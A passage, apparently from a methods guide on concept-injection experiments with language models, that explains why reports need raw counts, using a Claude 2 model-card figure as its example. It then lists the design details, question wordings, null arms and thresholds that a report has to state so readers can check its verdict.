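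Readers can repeat these calculations only if the report gives counts and explains what it counted. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses on four prompts. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out how often a single response was harmful. Similarly, if an injection report gave only the number of concepts named at least once, readers couldn't work out how often the model named a concept on a single trial.

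For a reader to check the verdict, the report must state:

- the model, layer, injection strength relative to the activation, and when the injection starts and stops;
- how the tester computed the vectors and chose the concepts and the cell, and whether the final trials were new;
- the exact wording of every question, including any prefill or list of options;
- the number of concepts, the trials per concept and the correct answers for each concept;
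- the number of replies in each response class, for each arm, and the judge's known errors;
- the type of null arm, with its hits and trials;
- the thresholds, the margin and the reason for it, the interval method, and when the tester fixed them;
- the counts behind the competence, effect and positive-control results in the same cell;
- the results for every question format tried, including those that found nothing.
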